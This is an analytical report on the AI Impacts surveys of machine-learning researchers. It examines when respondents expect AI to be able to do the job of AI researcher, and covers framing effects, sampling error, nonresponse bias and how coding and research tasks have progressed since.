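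The 2023 limits come from a chart that lists the milestones from earliest to latest. Truck driver comes between two tasks that respondents expected in about 12 years, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, so its date must be about 2035. Retail salesperson comes just before those two tasks and had a later date than in the 2016 survey, so its date must be between 2031 and 2035. Surgeon also had a later date than in the 2016 survey, and AI researcher comes between surgeon and FAOL, so the date for AI researcher was after 2053 and before 2116.

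The limits for 2022 come from a second chart, in which Grace and colleagues sort the milestones by how far their dates moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI researcher falls between HLMI, which moved 13 years earlier, and FAOL, which moved 48 years earlier. The date for AI researcher was therefore 13 to 48 years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2023 survey.

The journal paper gives two dates for FAOL from the 2016 survey, 2136 in its text and 2138 in a table. The original paper gives 122 years from 2016, which is 2138, but its abstract rounds this to 120 years. The 2136 date probably comes from the rounded number, so 2138 is the better figure.

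Grace and colleagues print 10% years for FAOL but not for the four jobs, and they print no 90% years for either.

### AI researcher came after every task

In 2023, respondents expected the job of AI researcher to become fully automatable later than the other three jobs and after all 39 tasks had become feasible. They expected only full automation of labor (FAOL) to come later. The task they expected to become feasible last was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. They gave this a 50% chance of becoming feasible within 27 years, or by 2050.

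The forecast date for AI being able to do an AI researcher's job was also at least six years later than the 2047 date for HLMI. This gap is puzzling for the same reason as the larger gap between HLMI and FAOL.

In 2016, respondents also expected AI researcher to be the last of the four jobs that AI would be able to do. This held in all three regions, and the gap was large. Respondents from Asia, for example, expected AI to be able to do a surgeon's job in 31 years and an AI researcher's job in 109 years.

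The same respondents put FAOL 104 years away, five years before AI researcher. These dates are inconsistent, because AI researcher is one of the occupations that FAOL covers. A consistent respondent would put AI researcher no later than FAOL, and an average of consistent curves would keep that order. Some people must have contradicted themselves or skipped one of the questions, or the fitted curves must have distorted their answers. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question across all regions, so a few odd answers could have reversed the order in one region.

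### The raw answers from 2016

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the web page on the first wave, gives medians of the numbers respondents entered, without curve fitting. It reports the two framings separately, while the aggregate forecast combines them.

| Job | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
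| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| Write-in job | 50, 100, 200 | 0%, 0%, 3.5% |

For truck driver, the median answer in both framings was a 50% chance after ten years. For surgeon, the median answer reached a 50% chance after 30 years in one framing and after 50 in the other. Of the three jobs, AI researcher had the widest gap. Respondents asked for a number of years gave a median of 50 years, or 2066, for a 50% chance, while those asked for the probability in 50 years gave a median of 10%.

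Quoting 2066 as the 2016 survey's date for AI researcher is misleading, although it is the easiest number to find, because it is the median from only one framing. The aggregate forecast, which also includes the more sceptical half of the sample, is at least 30 years later.

At least half of the respondents given the fixed-years framing saw no chance that the job of AI researcher would be fully automatable by 2026, which is why the median in the last column is 0%. The median for truck driver for the same year was 50%.

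Respondents expected AI researcher to be the last of the four named jobs to become fully automatable, but not the last of all jobs. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median time until a 50% chance was 50 years for AI researcher, 90 years for full automation of labor (FAOL) and 100 years for the job each respondent had written in. The last two are again in the wrong order, since FAOL can't arrive before the write-in job becomes fully automatable.

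Raw medians should only be compared with other raw medians, which are available for FAOL in both 2016 and 2023. In 2016 the medians for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 50, 90 and 200 years, and Adamczewski gives 40, 70 and 100 years for 2023. The raw median date for a 50% chance therefore moved 13 years earlier, from 2106 to 2093, while the aggregate date moved 22 years earlier, from 2138 to 2116.

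### How the dates moved between waves

Grace and colleagues report that the forecast dates for all four jobs were earlier in 2023 than in 2022. They also tested the changes, using only the respondents who were given the fixed-probabilities framing. For each milestone, they compared the two surveys' trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers at both ends, so that a single answer of a million years can't distort the result much.

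| Milestone | Drop in years until a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | 0.91 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | 0.006 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | 0.04 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | 0.007 |
| Write-in job | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 | 0.03 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 | 0.005 |

The forecast date for AI researcher moved much further than the dates for the other three jobs, partly because it was so distant to begin with. Someone who thinks a job is 15 years from automation can't take 22 years off that estimate.

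The test seems to compare waiting times rather than calendar years. More than a year passed between the two waves, so people whose expected date stayed the same would give a waiting time about a year shorter in 2023. That difference is small compared with a drop of 22 years, but for truck driver, an unchanged waiting time means the expected date moved about a year later. Grace and colleagues still list truck driver among the jobs that moved earlier, so the change in the aggregate was probably tiny or came mainly from people with the fixed-years framing.

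Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon, and an earlier date only for AI researcher. The delay is clearest for truck driver. In 2016 respondents thought machines would be able to do the job in 11 years, and in 2023 they thought it would take another 12.

Meanwhile, the FAOL forecast first moved 26 years later, from 2138 to 2164, and then 48 years earlier, to 2116. During the first move, between 2016 and 2022, respondents also became more sceptical about automating the three other named jobs, but less sceptical about automating their own job, AI researcher. It is also the only one of the four jobs that people can do almost entirely at a computer.

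### How much of this could be noise?

Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, including some whose answers the team would later have removed as invalid. In 2022, 202 people gave valid answers. A rough calculation shows how far chance can move a date with samples of this size.

In the 50% year, the aggregate is an average of n probabilities that equals 50%. Because each probability lies between 0% and 100%, their standard deviation can be at most 50 percentage points. The standard error of the average is then at most 50/√n points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. The table converts this margin to years by dividing it by the curve's average rise per year between the 10% year and the 50% year.

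| Wave | Answers about FAOL | Margin in percentage points | Rise of the curve per year | Margin in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 97 | ±10 | 0.39 points | ±25 |
| 2022 | 202 | ±7 | 0.35 points | ±20 |
| 2023 | 774 | ±3.5 | 0.51 points | ±7 |

The margins assume the largest possible disagreement between respondents, which makes them too wide. On the other hand, the curves probably flatten as they approach 50%, which would make the true margins wider again, especially on the late side. They are good enough for judging the changes in FAOL. For a difference between two waves, the margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

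- From 2016 to 2022 the date moved 26 years later, with a margin of about 32 years. This could easily be chance.
- From 2022 to 2023 it moved 48 years earlier, with a margin of about 21 years. This is very unlikely to be chance alone.
- From 2016 to 2023 it moved 22 years earlier, with a margin of about 26 years. This could also be chance.

So the 2022 wave is the outlier. Perhaps researchers' views on FAOL changed little between 2016 and 2022, and the 2022 sample happened to include more sceptics than usual. In that case, some of the 48-year drop would reflect a return to a more typical sample.

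Similar numbers of people answered the question about AI researcher, because it was part of the same block. The change from 2022 to 2023 is probably real. Its p-value is 0.007, and even a strict correction for testing four jobs would raise this to only about 0.03. The drop for surgeon would not be significant after that correction. Grace and colleagues ran 39 of these tests, one for each timing question asked in both waves. If nothing had changed, about two of them should have produced a p-value below 0.05, but 13 did, all with shifts toward earlier dates. The size of the drop for AI researcher is much less certain, since the confidence interval runs from 9 to 35 years.

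The evidence for a change since 2016 is weaker. Grace and colleagues report no test for it, and the 2016 date for AI researcher could be off by a couple of decades in either direction. Respondents from Europe and North America also gave dates for this job that were 44 years apart in that wave. If a few more Europeans had answered, the 2016 date would have been earlier and the later drop smaller.

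The eight-year delay for truck driver is harder to attribute to chance, even though the 2016 sample was just as small. The raw answers suggest that the truck driver curve was rising by two or three percentage points a year near 50%, so an error of ten percentage points would move the date it reached 50% by only four or five years.

Changes to the survey, as well as sampling error, can move the forecast dates. The 2023 wave covered four additional publication venues, but this had almost no effect on the forecast for AI researcher. The 50% point for people who had published at the two original conferences differed from that of the others by about five months. For FAOL the difference was about six years, still small compared with the 48-year change in that forecast. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023. Nobody has measured the effect of this, and respondents' answers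 about distant events depend heavily on how the question is asked.

Asking the same people again is a better way to separate changes of mind from changes in the sample. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a related one from 2019 and gave them the questions they had received before. Its write-up of the 2022 results includes no figures from this panel for any of the jobs.

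### The 2024 wave

The title of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 wave ends with "sooner than we thought", but neither AI Impacts' announcement nor Portfolio's article on the results gives a date for when respondents expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job.

The article puts FAOL 56 years after HLMI, the smallest gap of any wave. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. If the 2024 date for HLMI is no later than the previous 2047, as the article's title suggests, the date for FAOL is no later than 2103, which would be earlier than in any previous wave. In 2023, respondents expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job before FAOL. If AI Impacts asked about the job again and the order held, its 50% year would also be before 2103.

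## How far did respondents disagree?

In 2023, respondents disagreed widely about when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive. The middle 70% of those who got the fixed-probabilities framing put a 50% chance of FAOL anywhere from 20 to 200 years away. Fewer figures exist for the job of AI researcher, but in 2016 the predicted date for automating it depended heavily on which framing respondents got.

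### What the published intervals measure

A forecast can have a wide uncertainty band because each respondent is unsure, because respondents disagree, or because the sample is too small to estimate the average precisely. Surveying more people narrows the band only in the last case.

In their charts for the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves, Grace and colleagues draw a bar for each job from the year when the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. They explain in the 2016 paper that the bars show respondents' uncertainty and not "estimation uncertainty", so the bars leave out sampling error. But the bars combine each respondent's own uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents, because the aggregate forecast is an average of everyone's curves.

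Suppose 100 people all give a job a 25% chance of being fully automatable by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2100. The bar runs from 2040 to 2100. It would cover the same years if 25 people were certain it would happen by 2040, 50 were certain it would happen between 2040 and 2100, and 25 were certain it would take longer. So the bar doesn't show whether respondents disagreed with each other or were each unsure.

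The same point can be written as a formula. If μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of respondent i's curve, the variance of the aggregate forecast is

average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

where the σᵢ² measure people's own uncertainty and the spread of the μᵢ measures disagreement. With more respondents, both parts settle near their values for the whole population, which can be large. Only the sampling error of the average shrinks towards zero. Grace and colleagues warn in the journal paper that the confidence band is thinner in 2023 because of the larger sample, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

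Grace and colleagues show the 25% to 75% intervals for AI researcher, truck driver and surgeon only as bars in charts, without printing the endpoints. The closest printed figures are AI Impacts' raw medians from 2016, which show how unsure a typical respondent was. The median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance were 75 years apart for AI researcher, 40 for surgeon and 15 for truck driver.

However, respondents were about equally unsure about all three jobs relative to how far away the dates were. The 90% answer was four times the 10% answer for both AI researcher and truck driver, and five times for surgeon. So the range for AI researcher was wide mainly because respondents thought the job would take so long to automate.

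### How far apart were the individual answers?

For HLMI and FAOL, Adamczewski gives percentiles of the raw 2023 answers, which make it possible to compare people's own uncertainty with their disagreement. These are the figures for the fixed-probabilities framing:

| | Median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance | Middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 and 50 years | 7 to 50 years |
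| FAOL | 40 and 100 years | 20 to 200 years |

For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the typical respondent's own range was about as wide as the range of opinion between respondents. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the median 90% answer was 2.5 times the median 10% answer, while the top of the range of opinion was ten times the bottom. Most of the spread in the FAOL forecast therefore seems to come from disagreement between respondents rather than from each respondent's own uncertainty.

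The fitted curves also suggest that respondents disagreed about FAOL. Adamczewski looked at the probability each person's curve gave to FAOL by certain years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the probabilities were very low and a minority were high. For 2080 and 2100, there were two big clusters, near 0% and near 100%. If most respondents had been unsure whether FAOL would arrive this century, their probabilities would have bunched in the middle. Adamczewski found no such split for HLMI.

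For AI researcher, he plots only the average and median curves, and neither he nor Grace and colleagues report quartiles of the individual answers. The FAOL answers still suggest limits on how many respondents expected a late date, because the job of AI researcher should be automated no later than FAOL. Between 15% and 50% of respondents with the fixed-probabilities framing put a 50% chance of FAOL more than 100 years away, so at most half should have done so for AI researcher, and probably far fewer did. Very few people answered "never" for FAOL, so probably fewer than 1% did for AI researcher.

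Respondents also disagreed about jobs they expected machines to take over much sooner. When asked how likely it was that the job of retail salesperson would be fully automatable by 2043, they gave answers of which the middle half ranged from 30% to 90% and the middle 70% ranged from 10% to 98%.

Adamczewski thinks charts of the survey should show this disagreement directly, and he rates his confidence in this change as "very high". Grace and colleagues drew a random selection of individual curves, while he shades the area containing the middle half of the curves. In his pooled forecast for HLMI and FAOL, that area runs from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. He left out the more extreme half because a band containing 95% of the curves would have covered almost the whole chart.

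Many respondents seem to have picked round numbers. All nine percentiles Adamczewski gives for FAOL in the fixed-probabilities framing are multiples of five, and eight are multiples of ten. Rounding makes medians less informative. If 45% of people answer less than 50 years, 10% answer exactly 50 and 45% answer more, almost 5% could move from the late group to the early group without changing the median. A slightly bigger shift could move the median by a decade.

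For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts gives 90 years as the median for a 50% chance of FAOL, while the 2016 paper gives 100. Rounding might also explain this difference, but the paper's three medians for FAOL (50, 100 and 200 years) are the same as those for the write-in job, so someone may have copied the wrong row.

Respondents underestimated how much they disagreed, at least in 2016. More than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. In 2023, 44% of 671 people chose this answer, 46% chose "a moderate amount" and 10% chose "a lot". Nobody asked respondents the same question about the job of AI researcher.

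### How much did the framing matter?

In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those given the fixed-years framing. Each group had more than 800 randomly assigned people, so differences between their members can't plausibly explain the twofold gap.

Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison for the AI researcher job, but the raw medians from 2016 allow a similar one. If the median answer for when the chance reaches 50% is 50 years, then half of the respondents see at least a 50% chance by year 50. The median probability for that year is therefore 50%, which can be compared with the median from the fixed-years framing.

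| 2016 wave | Years from the survey | Median chance, fixed-probabilities framing | Median chance, fixed-years framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The change of framing lowered the odds for AI researcher by a factor of nine, from even to 9 to 1 against. The odds for surgeon fell by the same factor, from 9 to 1 in favor to even. For truck driver, the odds changed only by a factor of three.

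For AI researcher, a curve fitted to the three median answers from the fixed-years framing (0%, 1% and 10%) reaches 50% at about 120 years, compared with 50 years in the other framing. The 120 is only a rough figure because it is extrapolated far beyond the last answer, but the difference of about 70 years is much bigger than the drop of "a quarter of a century" that AI Impacts reported for AI researcher between 2022 and 2023.

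It isn't clear why the fixed-years framing produces later dates. One possibility is that the fixed-probabilities framing presupposes that machines will eventually reach a 90% chance. A sceptic has to answer it with "never" or a very large number, but can simply enter zeros in the fixed-years framing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears for retail salesperson, a job that few people thought would be safe for long. The effect isn't limited to AI experts, since AI Impacts had earlier tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and found the same pattern for most of them.

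In the 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues say that earlier forecasting research had also found differences between the framings but had not established which gives more accurate predictions. They therefore average the two.

The average can describe a view that hardly anyone holds. If one person gave the 2016 medians for AI researcher from the fixed-probabilities framing and another gave those from the fixed-years framing, their average curve would reach 50% after about 73 years. By then, the first person's curve would be a little under 80% and the second's a little over 20%, so neither would call it an even chance. The combined date is also earlier than 85 years, the midpoint between their individual dates of 50 and 120 years, because the earlier curve is steeper. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with HLMI in 2023, when the combined date was 24 years away and the midpoint between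 17 and 34 years was 25.5.

Averaging the two framings distorts comparisons with other surveys more than comparisons over time, since each wave split respondents about equally between the framings. Earlier surveys about HLMI used the fixed-probabilities framing, so the fairest comparison is with the half of the 2023 sample given that framing. Their forecast was 17 years, or 2040, compared with the headline date of 2047.

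If the two halves of the sample had swapped questions, their answers would presumably have swapped too, so part of the spread in the combined forecast comes from the framing rather than from differences of opinion. This could explain some of the split over FAOL in 2080 and 2100, as the cluster near 0% may come mostly from people who got the fixed-years framing. Adamczewski acknowledges the problem and writes that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", but he thinks combining the framings is necessary to get a useful result.

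### The question that people skipped most

In 2023, respondents skipped the fixed-probabilities question about the AI researcher job more often than any other standard question. Of those who saw it, 90.3% answered, compared with an average of 96%, so roughly 25 more people skipped it than would have at the average rate.

Some respondents may have left the AI researcher row blank because they gave up before reaching it or missed it. In the questionnaire for the previous wave, by AI Impacts (2022), it was the last of four rows in a grid. If the 2023 grid had the same order, respondents had to type nine numbers before they got to it. Others may have found the job too vague to put a date on, or had no idea what to answer. The blanks therefore don't show that researchers avoided thinking about their own replacement.

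The lower skip rate in the fixed-years framing, where sceptics could enter zeros, is consistent with some of the blanks meaning "never". But those sceptics should have had the same trouble with FAOL, which people skipped less often even though it came later. Unless they answered inconsistently, "never" can't explain all of the extra blanks. Tiredness is also a weak explanation, because it should have led to at least as many blanks for FAOL. If respondents overlooked the last row, that would better explain why FAOL was skipped less often despite coming later, since it had a question of its own.

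AI Impacts did not ask people why they left a question blank, so the skip rate can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show whether the missing answers would have been early or late. If many of them would have been extreme, the published answers slightly understate how much researchers disagree about their own job.

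## Who answered, and who did not?

Between 10% and 21% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, depending on the wave. People in industry, women and highly cited authors answered less often, but correcting for this would probably move the date when machines are expected to be able to do an AI researcher's job by only a few years. The people who never opened the survey matter more, because they make up most of the list and their forecasts are unknown.

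### How AI Impacts found its respondents

For each wave, AI Impacts took authors' names from the previous year's papers, looked for their email addresses and wrote to them individually. It didn't post the survey publicly, where it might have spread mainly among people with a strong interest in the future of AI.

| Wave | Researchers invited | Contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
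| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | About 4,300* | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues in 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

*Calculated from the response rate.

In 2022, the team wrote to only half of the authors because the other half of the addresses it had collected went to another survey. The 2023 list began with about 21,800 names. Grace and colleagues found addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of these didn't work.

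The response rate fell with every wave. The latest drop may be smaller than it looks, because Portfolio's figure of 19,874 for the 2024 wave may include addresses that didn't work. With non-working addresses included, the 2023 rate would be 14%. Almost a quarter of the 2024 responses came from people the team had invited by mistake.

AI Impacts considers a 15% response rate typical or high for a survey of this kind. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. It also cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a 4% response rate. A typical response rate doesn't make a sample representative, though, since the other surveys may be biased too.

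Many respondents were fairly new to their field. In 2023, the median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest. These newer researchers may have pictured the job of AI researcher as a doctoral student's work rather than a lab head's. Of the 1,609 people whose HLMI forecasts Grace and colleagues sorted by region, 39% had been undergraduates in Asia, 31% in Europe and 26% in North America.

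### Fifty dollars and a vague invitation

Before the main 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered $50, or an equal donation, to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%, or about 1,000 people in each group. They report that the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, which led them to offer the reward to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so the payment works out at nearly $190 an hour.

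The pilot was far too small to show whether paid and unpaid respondents gave different dates for the AI researcher job. If 15% of the paid group answered and 28% of those were asked the job questions, only about 40 paid respondents gave a date.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks. Recipients could guess more about the topic from the names and affiliations in the emails or the links to earlier surveys. Most people had nine days to respond and got four reminders.

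In 2022, Grace tried several logos and affiliations in the survey invitation, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she reports that every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% or 9%, and that any differences between affiliations looked like noise. She adds that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

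These early rates were about half of the final 17%, which the team reached only after several reminders. So roughly half of the 2022 respondents probably needed more than one email, which makes it less likely that most were enthusiasts eager to take the survey.

Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it in 2023 and 73% in 2022. The lower rate matters less for the job questions than for later ones. The job questions were in the first of the questionnaire's seven parts, so anyone who gave up halfway through had already answered them.

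### Which groups answered less often?

Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders from the 2023 survey and looked them up in public sources. They compared the two groups by gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia. They guessed some of this information, so the true differences may be larger or smaller.

They report some gaps as a ratio between responders and non-responders and others relative to the overall response rate. To put them on one scale, let q be the overall response rate and r the ratio between a group's share of responders and its share of non-responders. The group's own response rate is then

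r·q / (r·q + 1 − q)

With q at 15%, this gives the following rates:

| Group | Published comparison | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% as common among responders as among non-responders | 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among responders as among non-responders | 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | 13% |

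These differences are moderate, but a survey about automating AI research would ideally include more people from industry and more highly cited authors, since many of them run large projects or work with the newest systems.

### Could these gaps move the date for AI researcher?

A missing group changes the aggregate forecast only if its members also hold different views. Because the aggregate is an average of probabilities, the size of the error in any given year is

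(group's share of everyone invited − its share of respondents) × (group's average probability − everyone else's)

In 2023, the 50% year for AI researcher was 30 to 93 years away, so the curve rose by an average of 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points a year before reaching 50%. An error of one percentage point would therefore move the 50% year by roughly half a year to two years, or somewhat more if the curve was flattening by then.

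Women were about 10% of those invited and, at the response rate above, would be about 7% of respondents. Even if their average probability differed from men's by 20 percentage points, this underrepresentation would shift the aggregate by 0.6 points, or about a year at most.

The gap for Asia is smaller, but it affects many more people. If people from Asia had responded at the average rate, their share of the sample would have been about 46% instead of 39%. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for the gap would therefore make the expected HLMI date less than a year earlier.

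For the AI researcher job, the correction might even make the date later. In the 2016 wave, respondents from Asia gave a later date for this job than Europeans but an earlier one than North Americans. When the three regions are weighted as in the 2023 sample, the date for Asia is about nine years later than the average for the other two. A correction based on those figures would make the overall date less than a year later, although the regional groups in 2016 were small.

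Industry could matter more, depending on how many invitees worked there. If 30% did, a figure made up for illustration, about 19% of respondents would come from industry. If people in industry also gave probabilities 20 points higher than academics did, the aggregate probability would be about two points too low and the forecast date one to four years too late.

This calculation leaves out researchers who were never on the list. Portfolio reports the team's view that the 2024 sample probably underrepresents staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Giving more weight to other industry respondents would only partly fix this, since people at companies that still publish may know little about their competitors' unpublished work.

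Grace and colleagues also tested whether people's backgrounds were linked to their forecasts, but they report tests only for HLMI and its consequences, not for the job of AI researcher. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the predicted HLMI date. But the groups compared were small. Each quarter of the citation ranking had between 53 and 63 people, so a group's average probability could be off by up to 13 or 14 points through chance, which corresponds to about seven years near the HLMI date. The test could therefore miss a difference of several years, in either direction, between senior and junior researchers.

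The groups in the regional comparison were roughly ten times as large, apart from a small "other" group, so the result for Asia is more reliable.

### Did the four new venues matter?

The team compared the job forecasts of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about 58% of the 2023 sample, with those of people who had published only at the four venues it added that year.

| Milestone | Difference in the 50% point between the two groups |
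|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 0.03 years |
| Surgeon | 0.2 years |
| Truck driver | 0.2 years |
| HLMI | 0.2 years |
| AI researcher | 0.4 years |
| FAOL | 6.3 years |

The two groups' estimates for AI researcher are within five months of each other, but their true averages could be several years apart. Roughly 450 and 325 people answered the job questions, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to seven percentage points, which corresponds to 4 to 14 years for AI researcher. The larger difference for FAOL could just as easily be due to chance.

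The comparison also doesn't cover people who don't publish at any of these venues, such as engineers at AI companies who build models but rarely write papers.

### Were worried researchers more likely to answer?

The best-known complaint about the sample is that people already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. In January 2024, a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks and so may never have opened the survey. The commenter also doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate was the best use of the money. Someone else replied that the response rate did not seriously undermine the main conclusions.

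AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers probably responded more often than others, since some knew about the survey and were keen to take it, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something similar would be developed, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

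The 7.6% figure gives a rough limit on how much this group could distort the date for AI researcher. Suppose the group made up the same share of those who answered the job questions, none of them belonged in the sample, and all of them were certain that machines would be able to do the job by the 50% year. Removing them would lower the average for that year from 50% to 46% and move the date two to eight years later. The real effect must be much smaller, because some of these people do belong in the sample and few can have been certain.

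However, someone can worry about AI without having thought about it "a great deal". The next answer down was "a lot", which AI Impacts explained as having thought enough to have one's own views. A table in the journal paper by Grace and colleagues lists 1,113 people, or 40% of the sample, in the top two categories for social impacts. This count may be wrong, because it implies that hardly any of the roughly 1,000 respondents between this group and those who had thought little about the issue gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. In the same table, 71% of the 1,113 gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance. Adding the people who had thought little about the issue but answered the same way brings the total to about 1,000, and only about 1,030 people in the whole sample gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

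People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about social impacts gave a median risk of 5% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the full sample. This is AI Impacts' strongest evidence, and it is a good defence of the risk result. However, AI Impacts has no matching comparison for the job of AI researcher, and interest in the topic might affect predicted dates more than the median risk.

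*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a seemingly opposite concern, that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The two biases would shift estimates of risk in opposite directions, but both would probably make the forecast dates earlier, since worried and optimistic researchers both tend to think that AI will become very capable. People who find the whole subject far-fetched would be missing from the sample, and they would presumably give later dates for the automation of the AI researcher job.

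Some people left after seeing the questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey in 2023, 492 (15%) answered nothing. Those 492 could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. But about 15,200 people, or 82% of those with working addresses, never opened the survey, so the questions can't have put them off.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why, and twelve did. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve answers are too few to generalize from, and even an answer like "no time" is hard to interpret, because someone more interested in the topic might have found the time.

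Non-responders were 85% of the people contacted in 2023, so even a modest difference in their views would matter. If their average probability for AI researcher was ten points lower than respondents', the average for everyone would be 8.5 points lower than respondents', and the forecast date would be 5 to 16 years later. If it was ten points higher, the date would be earlier by a similar amount. The comparison of 369 responders and 589 non-responders can't show whether their views differed, because people of the same age, region and employer can disagree completely about AI.

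Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to see how the answers change. For the AI researcher job, this would take a large experiment. If higher pay doubled the response rate and the extra people differed from the usual respondents by ten points, the higher-paid group's average would change by only five points. To distinguish that from chance, AI Impacts might need about 800 answers to the job question in each group, slightly more than it received in the entire 2023 wave.

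## What did they forecast for coding and research tasks, and what has happened since?

In 2023, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment website and of fine-tuning a language model by 2028. They gave it an even chance of replicating a machine learning paper by 2035 and of running and writing up a new study by 2042. As of October 2026, AI systems can very probably do both of the 2028 tasks, as well as write simple Python code and fix a security flaw in widely used software. Whether they can replicate a paper without help is disputed, and they did poorly in an independent test of original research.

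| Task | 50% year in the 2023 wave | Does AI meet the survey's standard in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2023 to 2028* | Yes, on the ordinary reading |
| Payment website | 2028 or earlier | Very probably |
| Fine-tuned language model | 2028 or earlier | Very probably |
| Security flaw | About 2030 to 2033* | Very probably |
| Replication | 2035 | Disputed |
| New study | 2042 | Not shown so far |

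*Not a published figure, but a limit that follows from other published results.

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues give waits of 12 and 19 years for the last two tasks. The limits for Python and the security flaw come from the same chart as the 2023 limits for the jobs. Python comes first of all 39 tasks, ahead of the payment website. The security flaw comes after writing a bestselling novel, which AI Impacts dates to about 2030, and is one of the 33 tasks that respondents expected within ten years.

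With around 250 answers per task, sampling error could move the replication date by about a year and a half and the new-study date by about two and a half years.

### "Without more input from humans"

The descriptions of the payment website, the fine-tuned model, the replication and the new study all include the condition "without more input from humans". The security task has the same condition in slightly different words, and the Python task has none. Read strictly, the condition is broken if a person restarts a crashed program or answers a question from the system. Many programmers now check and correct AI's work as it goes, so the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of whether it meets the survey's standard.

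The descriptions are less clear about how often a system has to succeed. One mathematics task requires a system to prove new theorems "routinely", but none of the six tasks in the table includes a similar word. A system that builds a working payment site in half of its attempts would arguably pass.

### Coding tasks

Chatbots could already write quicksort in readable Python when the 2023 survey went out. Respondents in 2016 had given this a 50% chance within 8.2 years, or by 2024, so their forecast was about right or slightly late. Only 36 people answered, and by the rough method used earlier for FAOL, chance alone could have shifted the forecast date by up to three years. It also remains unclear, as discussed earlier, whether a model counts if its training data included quicksort.

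Grace and colleagues still asked about this task in the 2023 wave because they kept all the old tasks on the list, whether or not they thought machines had already done them.

The evidence on the payment website is indirect. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. An experienced developer using a ready-made payment service might need one to three days to build a small online shop. That is only a guess, but it puts the task near the limit of what METR could reliably measure in May, and companies have released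 stronger models since.

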